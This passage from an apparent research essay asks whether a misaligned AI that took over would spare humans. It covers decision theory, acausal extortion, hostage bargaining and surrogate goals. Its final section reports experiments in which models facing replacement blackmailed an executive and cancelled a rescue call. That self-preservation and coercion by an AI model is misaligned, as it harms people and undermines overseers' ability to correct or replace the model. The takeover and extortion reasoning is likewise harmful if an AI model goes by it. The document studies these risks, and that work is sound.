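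*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes strengthening this motive by sending radio messages that ask aliens to treat any AI from Earth according to how it had treated its creators. One suggested target is the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away. An AI would have to wait about five million years without a reply before it could begin to conclude that nobody there was listening.

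Preserved humans would be flawed evidence that an AI could be trusted if it had seized power from its makers, because it would already have shown how it treated those who trusted it. Sparing them afterwards would show some restraint, but another civilisation might reasonably want to know how the AI had come to power.

Sparing people might also take too few resources to prove that an AI is decent, since a ruthless AI could set aside a billionth of its resources just as easily. The gift would be informative only if a ruthless AI wouldn't make it. Suppose that being trusted is worth 0.7 galaxies, and the AI gives people a whole galaxy to live in. A ruthless AI would end up 0.3 galaxies worse off. An AI that was fond of people, and got half a galaxy's worth of satisfaction from seeing them thrive, would end up 0.2 galaxies better off. Only the second AI would make the gift. So an effective signal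 would have to be generous, and the AIs most likely to send it would already care about people to some extent.

Aliens would also find it hard to check how people felt. They might never have seen a happy human, and an AI could make people smile at visitors by altering their brains. It could also kill everyone and send forged recordings. If aliens knew that forgery was easy, they would ignore the recordings, and the AI would have no reason to make them or to keep anyone alive. An AI that treated people well could invite inspectors, which would help if any were close enough to come. Over longer distances, there seems to be no good way to prove how people are treated.

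If AIs could read each other's programs, a stranger could check directly whether an AI would keep its promises and wouldn't need other evidence of its character. But an AI might not want to show its program to a stranger who could use it to find weaknesses, and it might worry that a more capable stranger would show it a misleading program in return. Preserved humans would then still be of some use as evidence, because the AI could let a stranger inspect them without exposing anything else.

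Aliens might not care how a superintelligence treats preserved humans. Governments rarely quarrel about how other countries treat animals, though Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over whaling and won in 2014. Bostrom has suggested that powerful civilisations or other beings might form a "cosmic host" with shared norms that a new superintelligence ought to respect. *What can we say about the cosmic host* questions whether alien minds would have anything like the human idea of rationality that such norms seem to rely on. If they didn't, an AI could only guess which behaviour would impress them.

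None of these difficulties gives an AI a reason to make people suffer. At worst, it might neglect them or fake their happiness.

### Three ways of making the decision

How much an AI would care about distant strangers depends partly on its decision theory. Under causal decision theory, it would spare people only if it expected this to cause something it wanted, such as a friendlier reception from aliens. It would lose this reason to spare them once it was sure that nobody would ever reward it.

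Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. An AI might reason that if it spares its makers, other AIs in its position probably do the same, so the universe is safer for AIs like itself. Or it might reason that killing its makers would be evidence of ruthless efficiency, and that ruthless AIs tend to survive. The theory doesn't settle which of these it should believe.

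Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running. An AI using it would consider what would happen if every AI running the same procedure made the same choice. If it wanted other AIs to be restrained, it would have a reason to be restrained itself, even towards people who could do nothing for it. This makes functional decision theory the most favourable to humans, provided that enough other AIs reason in the same way and that their restraint is useful to it.

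The link between agents doesn't have to be perfect. The prisoner's dilemma described earlier paid each player $10 for joint cooperation, $1 for joint defection and $15 for defecting alone. If *m* is the chance that the other player makes the same choice, an evidential reasoner should cooperate when

10*m* > *m* + 15(1 − *m*)

which is true when *m* is more than 62.5%.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether present AI models reason like this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six of the models always defected at 0%, always cooperated at 100%, and switched completely to cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, usually because it treated the other player's choice as beyond its control. The models mostly said they cooperated because it best served their own interests, and rarely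 mentioned the good of both players. So present models can reason acausally, but they differ in when they do.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) applies this kind of reasoning to civilisations that could never contact or observe each other. It assumes a universe large enough to contain vast numbers of them. Each may care what happens in the others' regions, and may get diminishing returns from pursuing its goals in its own. For example, an AI that wanted paperclips could leave a planet to the humans in its region, while a distant civilisation that liked humans made some paperclips. Both would gain if their choices were linked.

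The bargain still depends on at least one party wanting humans to be well. Two AIs that wanted only paperclips would gain nothing from each other's kindness to their makers, however similarly they reasoned. Acausal reasoning increases the number of civilisations an AI might deal with, but it can't make them care about humans. Each party must also guess what the others want, because it can't ask them.

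### In case somebody is watching

An AI that suspected it was in a simulation would have a more ordinary reason to behave well, since the people running the simulation could reward or punish it. Even an AI that used causal decision theory could accept this reason. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi suggests a way to encourage the suspicion. If humanity ever builds an aligned superintelligence, he wants it to be used to simulate many worlds like ours in which a misaligned AI takes over. A simulated AI that bound itself to leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years would get ten real planets as a reward. One that hurt people, or tried to find out whether it was in a simulation before binding itself, would get at best a computer to run on.

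Suppose an AI that has just taken over thinks there is a probability *p* that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing people loses it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if it isn't. It should therefore spare them if

10*p* > 1 − *p*

or whenever *p* is more than one in eleven, about 9%. Matolcsi accepts that the delay might matter more to an AI than the planet. He estimates that waiting a year would lose it at most a hundred-millionth of the resources within its reach, and thinks people would willingly offer a ten-millionth in return. This would again be ten times what it gave up.

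Matolcsi doesn't regard this as a threat, because an AI that refused could still retire safely on a server. He would give the AI ten planets for leaving living people free, with deductions for anyone killed in the takeover, but only two for keeping people as digital copies. An AI that took the offer seriously would have a reason not to hold people in miserable captivity to save resources.

Matolcsi quotes several objections from Soares. One is that humanity may have almost no chance of succeeding at alignment. If success required 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, the odds would be about one in 4 × 10²², and the few successful civilisations wouldn't have enough resources to buy even one star for the others. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are nearly that bad, and adds that the offer could come from any civilisation roughly like ours, including ones that prepared better. Soares's other main objection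 is that successful civilisations would rather keep the planets for themselves. This seems weaker, because a few people who felt strongly about it could supply the resources for the whole scheme, and Matolcsi says he would be one of them.

A harder problem is that an AI could imagine many kinds of simulator, some of which might reward it for kindness and others for pursuing its own goals as efficiently as possible. Matolcsi thinks descendants of humans would be the most likely to simulate Earth, so it would make the most sense to please them. He may be right, but nobody knows how likely a superintelligence would consider such simulators, or whether it would take the idea seriously.

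The scheme could also cause some of the suffering it is meant to prevent, because a convincing simulation of a takeover would contain many frightened people. Matolcsi would prefer the simulated people to feel nothing, or to be actors who had agreed to take part. If an AI could tell the difference, he would instead give them an afterlife good enough that they were glad to have existed.

### People as data about evolved life

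Humans would be more useful as research subjects to an AI that expected to meet aliens, because each civilisation would start with only its own history to learn from. If two civilisations exchanged records, each would have twice as many examples without having to give anything up.

This use gives the AI little reason to treat people either well or badly, because stored records would probably satisfy most alien historians. If a buyer wanted to see how humans behaved in a new situation, the AI could run an experiment, and the earlier arguments about experiments and simulations would apply.

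### Threats on behalf of strangers

Threats are the only use of preserved humans that clearly favours making them suffer. Greenblatt finds it unclear why anyone would want to do terrible things to such a powerless group, except that the AI could use them to threaten someone, which he thinks would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. He considers active motives to harm people unlikely overall.

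Greenblatt also points out that another power might hire the AI to hold the captives and carry out the threat. An AI that had no quarrel with anyone could then have a reason to make people suffer, provided the other power offered more than the AI expected to lose through retaliation or reduced trade.

Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes a similar danger among groups that share a future civilisation. Some groups could commit to producing things that others find terrible unless they receive more resources. If the others sometimes refused, carrying out the threats could destroy much of the future's value, or even make the future worse than nothing. A group wouldn't need human captives to make such a threat, as long as it knew what the others find terrible.

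An AI that met aliens who cared about humans would usually do better to sell them the preserved humans than to threaten to make those humans suffer. After a sale, the aliens would have no reason to retaliate and might trade again. Extortion might yield more resources if the aliens were rich, frightened and unable to fight, but it would also make them enemies who knew where the AI was.

### Why use humans at all

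A superintelligence that wanted to threaten another civilisation with suffering could wait until it knew its target and then create minds for that purpose, so it wouldn't have to keep humans for 200 million years. If the target loved its own species, minds modelled on that species would alarm it far more than humans would.

Made-to-order minds might also take less computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a digital copy of a person needs about 10¹⁸ calculations per second. If the AI could design a simpler mind that needed only 10¹⁵, the same computers could run 1,000 of them for every human. The AI would then choose humans only if the target minded a human's suffering more than 1,000 times as much as a simpler mind's.

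Aliens who had never heard of humans would hardly feel that way. Someone might if they knew the captives, had promised to protect them, or were human themselves. A rival AI from Earth is much more likely to meet one of these conditions than an alien from another galaxy.

The prospect of meeting aliens gives an AI only a weak reason to preserve humans as hostages. Any AI with enough computers could threaten to make something else suffer instead, whether or not it had kept any humans alive. It would be little comfort, though, if a threatener spared humans and made something else suffer.

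### Threats without any contact

In a large enough universe, there might be other humans, or creatures very like them, who had kept control of their AIs. They would be the most likely to care about captive humans, but most would be too far away ever to receive a message. A threat could reach them only through acausal reasoning. It would work like this:

1. A distant civilisation cares about humans everywhere, including those it can never see.
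2. It works out that an AI somewhere would hurt its captives unless the civilisation made paperclips in its own territory.
3. The AI, which wants paperclips everywhere, works out whether the civilisation would make them.
4. It spares the captives if it expects the civilisation to comply, and hurts them if it expects a refusal.
5. The civilisation knows this, and makes the paperclips to protect them.

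Unlike in ordinary extortion, neither side sees what the other does, so each has to predict it. Roko's basilisk also relies on prediction, but by one person rather than two superhuman predictors.

The quality of the AI's predictions limits how much the civilisation should be willing to pay. Suppose the AI correctly predicts the civilisation's choice with probability *s*. If the civilisation complies, the captives will still suffer with probability 1 − *s*, because the AI may wrongly expect a refusal. If it refuses, they will suffer with probability *s*. Complying therefore lowers the chance of harm by 2*s* − 1. If *D* is again what the demand would cost the civilisation and *H* is how bad it would find the harm, it should consider complying only if

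*D* < (2*s* − 1) × *H*

| How often the AI predicts the choice correctly | Most the civilisation should pay, if the harm is as bad as losing 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 51% | 2 |
| 75% | 50 |
| 99% | 98 |

These figures assume the civilisation is certain that the AI exists, isn't bluffing, and would otherwise act exactly as described. If the civilisation thought there was only a 1% chance of this, every figure would be a hundredth as large.

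The threat also depends on the AI's goals. An AI that cared only about its own reward signal, or only about paperclips it could reach, would gain nothing from paperclips in a region it could never visit. Even an AI that wanted paperclips everywhere might have to compete with others demanding corkscrews, or demanding that nobody make paperclips, and the civilisation couldn't satisfy them all.

All this requires abilities that no human has. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* tells readers frightened by such ideas that acausal extortion "really just doesn't work on humans". As with Roko's basilisk, nobody needs to do anything about it.

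A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees about humans but is less confident about what happens once superintelligences exist, since they might predict one another well enough to make such threats. The commenter thinks fully understanding the problem would require solving philosophical questions that people probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help, including whether agents who could predict each other this well would ever give in.

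## Whether capable bargainers would carry out their threats

A threat that works doesn't harm any captives. An AI that holds hostages against a rival will hurt them only if it makes a threat, the rival refuses, and the AI then goes through with it. If *m*, *r* and *e* are the chances of these three steps, each assuming that the previous one has happened, then

chance of harm = *m* × *r* × *e*

If there is a 50% chance that the AI threatens to harm the captives, a 50% chance that its rival refuses, and a 50% chance that the AI then carries out the threat, the captives are harmed 12.5% of the time. If the AI can commit itself to always carrying out refused threats, and its rival, seeing this, refuses only 10% of the time, the chance of harm falls to 5%. But threats that usually work are worth making more often, and if the AI makes one at every opportunity, the chance rises to 10%. Greater bargaining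 skill could therefore help or endanger the captives, depending on why threats fail.

### Why anyone fights

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made beforehand. Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of resources. Each has an even chance of winning them all in a war, and fighting would use up 20 units of each side's own resources. War is then worth an average of 30 units to each, so both would prefer any division that gave each side more than 30. One side's share could therefore fall anywhere between 30 and 70 units. The width of that range, 40 units, equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

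Fearon's main explanations for war are that the sides have private information they have reasons to misrepresent, and that they can't trust each other to keep a deal. He is less convinced that wars happen because the sides can't divide what they are fighting over, since they could usually compensate each other with something else or draw lots.

Private information can leave no deal that both sides would accept. If each AI privately believed it had an 80% chance of winning, each would expect 60 units from a war, and no division of 100 units could give both of them that much. They could compare evidence, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength, so neither would have much reason to believe the other.

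Hostages create a similar problem, because the captor may not know how much the rival cares about them. Suppose the captor thinks the rival would give up either 30 or 90 units to save them, with equal probability, and that hurting them would use up 1 unit. A demand for 29 units would always succeed. A demand for 89 would succeed only half the time, but the captor would gain an average of 44 units. So it would demand 89 and hurt the captives half the time. If it knew how much the rival would give up, it could demand 29 or 89 to match, gain an average of 59, and never hurt anyone.

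A rival superintelligence might be able to prove how much it cared, perhaps by letting the captor inspect part of its program. A rival that would pay only 30 would be glad to prove it, so the captor could infer that any rival that refused inspection cared a lot. Better methods of inspection would therefore tend to reveal how much every rival cared, even those that wanted to hide it. Mistakes would still be possible. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of someone who takes a sincere nuclear threat for a bluff.

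Distrust could also prevent a deal, because a captor that had received a ransom would be richer and could make the same threat again. AIs might overcome this distrust better than states do, if they could make binding commitments that others could verify.

### Commitments that clash

The ability to make binding commitments creates a different danger. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If it takes time to verify what the other side has done, both might lock in 60% before either finds out. The two demands could not both be met, and neither successor could back down.

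The AIs could try to avoid conflict by each promising to drop its demand if the two demands are incompatible. But an AI known to back down gives the other a reason to demand more. DiGiovanni points out that both might see this and stick to unconditional demands.

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described this in 2019 as a commitment race. If the first side to commit gets the better deal, each has a reason to commit as early as possible, when it has thought least about the consequences. Waiting to see what the other side has done would prevent a clash, but an AI that always waited would usually have to accept whatever the other side left it. DiGiovanni suggests that an AI could even close the channels through which it would learn of the other's commitments, to show that an early commitment wouldn't influence it. The other AI might do the same, and each would then choose without knowing what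 the other had committed to.

An AI's best demand depends on what it expects the other AI to demand. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units, and each must commit to demanding 40 or 60 without seeing the other's choice. They split the units equally if both demand 40 and fight if both demand 60.

| | The other demands 40 | The other demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Demand 60 | 60 | −100 |

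If *p* is the chance that the other AI demands 60, then demanding 60 is better when

60(1 − *p*) − 100*p* > 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*

which is true when *p* is below 1 in 15, or about 6.7%. If both AIs demand 60 exactly that often, neither can do better by changing its behaviour, and they fight less than once in 200 meetings. But if each wrongly thinks there is only a 1% chance that the other will demand 60, both will demand it and they will certainly fight.

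Game theorists usually assume that players reach an equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. DiGiovanni drops this assumption because AIs that commit without looking may have mistaken beliefs about each other. Even well-informed AIs might not know which equilibrium to expect. In this example, the first AI gets 60 in one equilibrium and the second AI gets 60 in another. Sauerberg and Oesterheld, in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), call the general problem of choosing among equilibria unsolved and arguably unsolvable.

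Two AIs that reasoned in exactly the same way might both settle on an equal split without communicating, but they would need to share more than a decision theory. They could both accept functional decision theory, for example, and still have different evidence about each other or simplify the problem differently.

### Never giving in

A target could also commit itself to refusing all threats. The best-known argument for this comes from functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a blackmailer with information whose publication would do a million dollars of damage to both her and her victim. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000, but she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts people perfectly and starts the program only if she expects to be paid.

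"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" describes a blackmailer who can start a program that will publish information damaging to both her and her victim. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She predicts the victim's choices perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay. A victim who follows causal decision theory will pay, because by the time the demand arrives, paying $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. A victim who follows functional decision theory would refuse, knowing that her prediction depends on how they decide, so she leaves them alone.

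Real predictions would be less than perfect. Suppose a captor threatens only targets that it expects to give in, predicts them correctly with probability *s*, and always carries out failed threats. As before, *D* is what giving in would cost the target and *H* is how bad it would find the threatened harm. A target that always gives in loses an average of *sD*. A target that always refuses gets a threat only when the captor predicts wrongly, and loses an average of (1 − *s*)*H*. Refusing is therefore the better policy when

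*s* > *H* / (*D* + *H*)

If *D* is 20, the captor has to be right more than 83% of the time when *H* is 100, and more than 98% of the time when *H* is 1,000. So a target that cares a lot about the hostages should adopt this policy only if the captor is a very good predictor.

The captor could adopt a stubborn policy of its own and threaten everyone, whatever it expected them to do. The target would then lose 100 units every time it refused, but only 20 if it gave in. If the target could predict this, it would have a reason to give in, and the captor would benefit from its stubbornness. Each side does well by being stubborn if the other is flexible, and functional decision theory doesn't determine which of them should be flexible.

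If the captor has already committed to carrying out its threat and the target has already committed to refusing, the captives suffer and neither side gains anything. The captor loses less from this than the target does, so it might hold to its threat even if it expected nearly every target to refuse.

A policy of refusing threats also requires a definition of a threat. Suppose two AIs are dividing a star system. One thinks they should split it equally, and the other thinks each should get a share in proportion to what it has built there. Each could sincerely regard the other's demand as extortion and refuse it on principle.

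Yudkowsky has suggested a softer policy for such disagreements, in which an AI accepts unfair demands just rarely enough that its opponent gains nothing by making them. If the AI thinks 50 is a fair share for its opponent and the opponent demands 60, it could accept with a probability slightly below five in six. The opponent would then average just under 50, which is less than it would have got by asking for 50. But if the opponent sincerely thinks 60 is fair and won't accept less, the two will still clash about one time in six.

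### Surrogate goals

An AI could instead try to make failed threats harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post. A surrogate goal is an added goal that draws threats away from what an agent's principal really cares about. (The principal is whoever the agent acts for, which could be a person or an earlier version of the same AI.)

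Baumann's example of a surrogate goal is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 centimetres. If an AI that values humans adopts this goal, and becomes as likely to give in to a threat to make the sphere as to a threat to hurt captives, a captor can threaten to make the sphere instead. If the AI still refuses and the captor carries out the threat, the captor makes a sphere without causing any additional suffering.

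The table below shows how this could benefit both sides. Hurting the captives would use 1 unit of the captor's resources, and making the sphere would use half a unit. The rival's payoffs count only what it cared about before it adopted the surrogate goal.

| | Captor, threatening captives | Rival, threatened with harm to captives | Captor, threatening to make the sphere | Rival, threatened with the sphere |
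|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival gives in | 20 | −20 | 20 | −20 |
| The rival refuses and the captor carries out the threat | −1 | −100 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average if the rival gives in 70% of the time | 13.7 | −44 | 13.85 | −14 |

The 70% figure doesn't matter much, because neither side loses by the switch to the sphere, whatever the chance *q* that the rival gives in, as long as *q* is the same for both threats. On average, the captor gains 0.5(1 − *q*) and the rival gains 100(1 − *q*), and neither amount can be negative. The captor still gets as much from successful threats as before, so the surrogate goal doesn't leave it worse off.

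This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed the general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their model, players have representatives play a game for them and can agree to change the representatives' instructions. The players might rule out some strategies and tell the representatives to value the outcomes differently, to guarantee that no player does worse than if the representatives had played the original game as well as they could.

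Such guarantees still need some assumptions about how the representatives play. A typical one is that they will play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels, as people would play chess the same way with red and blue pieces. In the table, the threat to make the sphere is supposed to be the old threat with a new label. Under this assumption, the players can improve the outcome without predicting who would have given in.

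Simulating a war is another kind of safe Pareto improvement, besides surrogate goals. DiGiovanni suggests that AIs could agree to bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if they failed to reach a deal, they would simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting. A historical precedent is single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies. If simulated soldiers could suffer, the AIs would have to simulate the war without them.

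### Why the threatener has to believe it

The captor will threaten to make the sphere only if it believes the AI really has the surrogate goal. An AI that secretly regarded the sphere as harmless would be tempted to refuse more often, so a captor that suspected this would go back to threatening to harm people. Similarly, a merchant might promise robbers that he will treat toy guns like real ones, so that nobody gets shot. But the robbers will keep their real guns if they suspect that he will resist toy guns more.

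For this reason, humans probably couldn't defend themselves with surrogate goals. If a missile submarine's crew announced that they now dreaded platinum spheres as much as the deaths of their families, nobody would believe them. An AI that could change its own goals and let others inspect the change would be better able to use this defense.

An AI with a surrogate goal should care slightly more about the surrogate than about the original goal, so that threateners have a reason to target the surrogate instead. It could also become less likely to give in to threats against people. However, this might backfire if a careless captor didn't notice the surrogate goal and threatened people anyway.

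### Trying it with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner that it will spread damaging rumours unless he pays for a place in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The model had to be as likely to give in to the surrogate threat as it had originally been to the ordinary one.

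The team first had to adjust how the models responded to ordinary threats. Some hardly ever gave in, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in as readily to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as to real ones. The team therefore added instructions that made the models' responses more varied and told them not to give in to pointless threats.

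They then compared four methods:

1. Explain surrogate goals in the prompt and ask the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired responses.
3. Ask the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, have it translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and then ask for a response to the translation. Each step happens in a separate conversation.
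4. Use the same three steps, but with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, followed closely by the three-step method. The simple prompt did much worse. An advantage of the three-step method is that the model making the final decision isn't told that the threat was harmless, so that information can't influence the decision. But GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threats, leaving usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

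A surrogate goal shouldn't affect anything except responses to threats. For example, an AI that cared about preventing money from being burned might waste effort campaigning against art projects that burned banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for such side effects in 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by slightly more than 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The simple prompt also noticeably lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. The three-step method had little or no such effect, and the team recommends it overall.

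These results show that a surrogate goal can work in simple cases, even with models that were already old in 2026 (the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024). But the models could only give in or refuse, and each surrogate threat had an obvious equivalent. The experiment also tested only the target's side of the bargain. It didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it, which is probably a harder question.

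### When both sides would agree

A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone better off if everyone adopts it, but an AI might still expect to do better by not adopting it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when agents would choose to adopt one. In the model, each agent submits a program that can read the other's code. A program can include a renegotiation step, which runs only if the original demands would lead to conflict. Both programs then propose alternatives that are better for both sides, and adopt one if their proposals match.

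In DiGiovanni's example, one AI demands 50% of the influence over a successor's values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get its way. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree. But both have also proposed that each should try to take over without using doomsday devices, so they do that instead. The result is less destructive, even though neither has lowered its demand.

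DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved that under fairly mild conditions on what the agents believe about each other, each would always prefer to use renegotiation. Under similar conditions, each would be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee both sides a minimum payoff, which is the least that side could get from any efficient deal. A deal is efficient if no change could make one side better off without making the other worse off. In effect, no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything.

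In the sphere example, the rival's minimum is −20, its payoff if it pays the whole ransom, and the captor's is 0, its payoff if it leaves the captives alone and receives nothing. If their demands clashed, they could agree that the rival would destroy 20 units of its own resources and the captor would spare the captives. This seems wasteful, but both would prefer it to the captor's carrying out the threat. Neither side would have a reason to cause a clash, since it would do no better than if it had conceded. The proof guarantees each agent only its minimum, so they could still waste a lot of resources.

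The result assumes that the agents maximise expected utility, commit fully and independently of each other, and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. It also assumes that they don't expect an opponent to bargain harder just because it has opted out of renegotiation. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need commitments to be independent, but this still needs checking. One of the paper's algorithms also needs revision, because it offers an opponent a fallback unconditionally, which the opponent could exploit.

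In 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk listed three obstacles that could make an agent prefer to opt out of a safe Pareto improvement. One is that making conflict less harmful gives both sides an incentive to demand more. In the earlier example, where each AI lost 100 units if they fought, an AI would demand 60 only if it thought the chance of the other doing the same was below 6.7%. If a safe Pareto improvement reduced that loss to zero, it would demand 60 at any chance below 20%. An AI might therefore agree to the improvement only if it could verify that the other's demands would stay the same.

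Another obstacle is that refusing an arrangement that softens conflict may signal aggressiveness. A driver who removed the airbags before a game of chicken would look more determined, and the other driver might be more likely to swerve. An AI could likewise refuse such arrangements in the hope that its opponents would think it aggressive and make concessions.

The third obstacle is agreeing on which improvement to adopt. A captor might want to settle failed negotiations with a simulated war that it expected to win, while its rival preferred to toss a coin. Both would prefer either method to real harm, but they could fail to agree on one, just as they had failed to agree on the ransom. The minimum payoff that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved partly solves this, because the agents can secure it without first agreeing on a particular improvement.

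Early decisions could also make safe Pareto improvements impossible later. DiGiovanni imagines developers who sensibly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. Adopting surrogate goals before making other commitments might also be important. An AI that chose its demands once it no longer feared the consequences of a clash might choose more aggressive ones, giving others less reason to cooperate with it.

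### Whether intelligence makes failure rarer

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he finds several common arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. In his later research agenda, he similarly expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, though he doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely.

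A more intelligent captor would probably have fewer failed threats to carry out, because it should be better at estimating what a rival will concede, proving its own intentions and finding alternatives to violence. But intelligence helps less if an AI commits itself before thinking carefully, or if the two sides have different ideas of fairness. General ability also doesn't guarantee skill at this kind of bargaining. DiGiovanni has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

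The optimistic argument also assumes that both sides have something to gain from avoiding harm. Fearon's states lose a great deal by fighting, whereas a captor might lose almost nothing by hurting captives. In the sphere example, switching threats gains the captor an average of only 0.15 units. If checking the rival's surrogate goal used up 0.2 units, the captor wouldn't do it. The rival gains an average of 30, however, so it could easily give the captor enough to make switching worthwhile, if it thought of this in time. A captor that wanted people to suffer for its own satisfaction would have a reason to reject the sphere.

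Total suffering could rise even if captors carried out a smaller share of their threats. If better bargaining cut the chance that a captor carried out its threat from 5% to 0.5%, but the captor could threaten a hundred times as many digital copies, the expected number of victims would be ten times as high.

The risk of failure is probably highest soon after AIs become able to make binding commitments. They might then be able to lock in demands before they can inspect each other's goals or verify a surrogate. If they got through that period without making rash commitments, they should rarely carry out threats afterwards, though nobody can yet say how rarely.

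## What experiments on present AI models show

Researchers can test whether present AI models hurt or coerce people when the models gain from it, though nobody can observe a superintelligence bargaining over captives. Some experiments gave a model something to gain by harming someone, and others produced models that were malicious for no apparent reason.

### Blackmail by models facing replacement

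In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of 16 leading models from several companies. Salib's *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025) describes the study's design. The researchers told each model that it handled email for a company, and usually gave it a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. One email showed that an executive called Kyle planned to shut the model down and replace it, and another showed that he was having an affair. In some versions, further emails showed that colleagues had tried and failed to talk him out of the shutdown.

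Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, according to VentureBeat. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a typical message, Claude warned Kyle that his wife and the board would hear about the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

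When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the company's, no model blackmailed anyone. Either condition alone was enough to produce misconduct. Some models blackmailed someone even when the replacement would have the same goals, which should have made replacement less of a problem. In one such run, Claude Opus 4 reasoned that it couldn't verify Kyle's assurances about the new system.

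The harm looks instrumental, since it occurred only when it was useful. But Kyle's suffering was of no use to the models, which relied only on his fear of exposure. In a more extreme test, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the models cancelled the emergency call about 60% of the time on average. His death would have prevented the replacement, but any pain he felt would have been a side effect.

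The blackmail test also measured only whether models made threats, not whether they would carry them out if the target refused.

### Criticism and later tests

Critics doubt that such experiments reveal much about what models are generally inclined to do. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes and too readily attributed human traits to animals.

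Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tried a more systematic approach in *Propensity Inference*, building 11 workplace settings in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing it. They varied 12 features of each setting and collected over 600,000 responses from 23 models. Six of the features, such as whether the misconduct would work and whether anyone would review it, should matter to an agent that chooses its means strategically. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and explicit instructions to behave well.

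The features related to incentives explained the models' behaviour about as well as the features that had little to do with what the models stood to gain. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's, though this varied a lot from model to model.

The first versions of these tests typically produced no misconduct, so the team modified them until some appeared. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues warn that this can mislead researchers. If researchers tune a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat, misconduct will probably fall simply because they have disturbed the tuned scenario. Anthropic's researchers had also adjusted their scenarios to elicit blackmail, so their comparison is weaker evidence of a motive than it first seems. Still, a fall from 96% to zero is probably too large for tuning alone to explain.

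Later models do much better on the original test. In a small replication with about three runs per model, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that models from several companies refused to blackmail when they reasoned in the ordinary way. It calls for harder and less public scenarios, since models may have learned about the published ones in training. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly.

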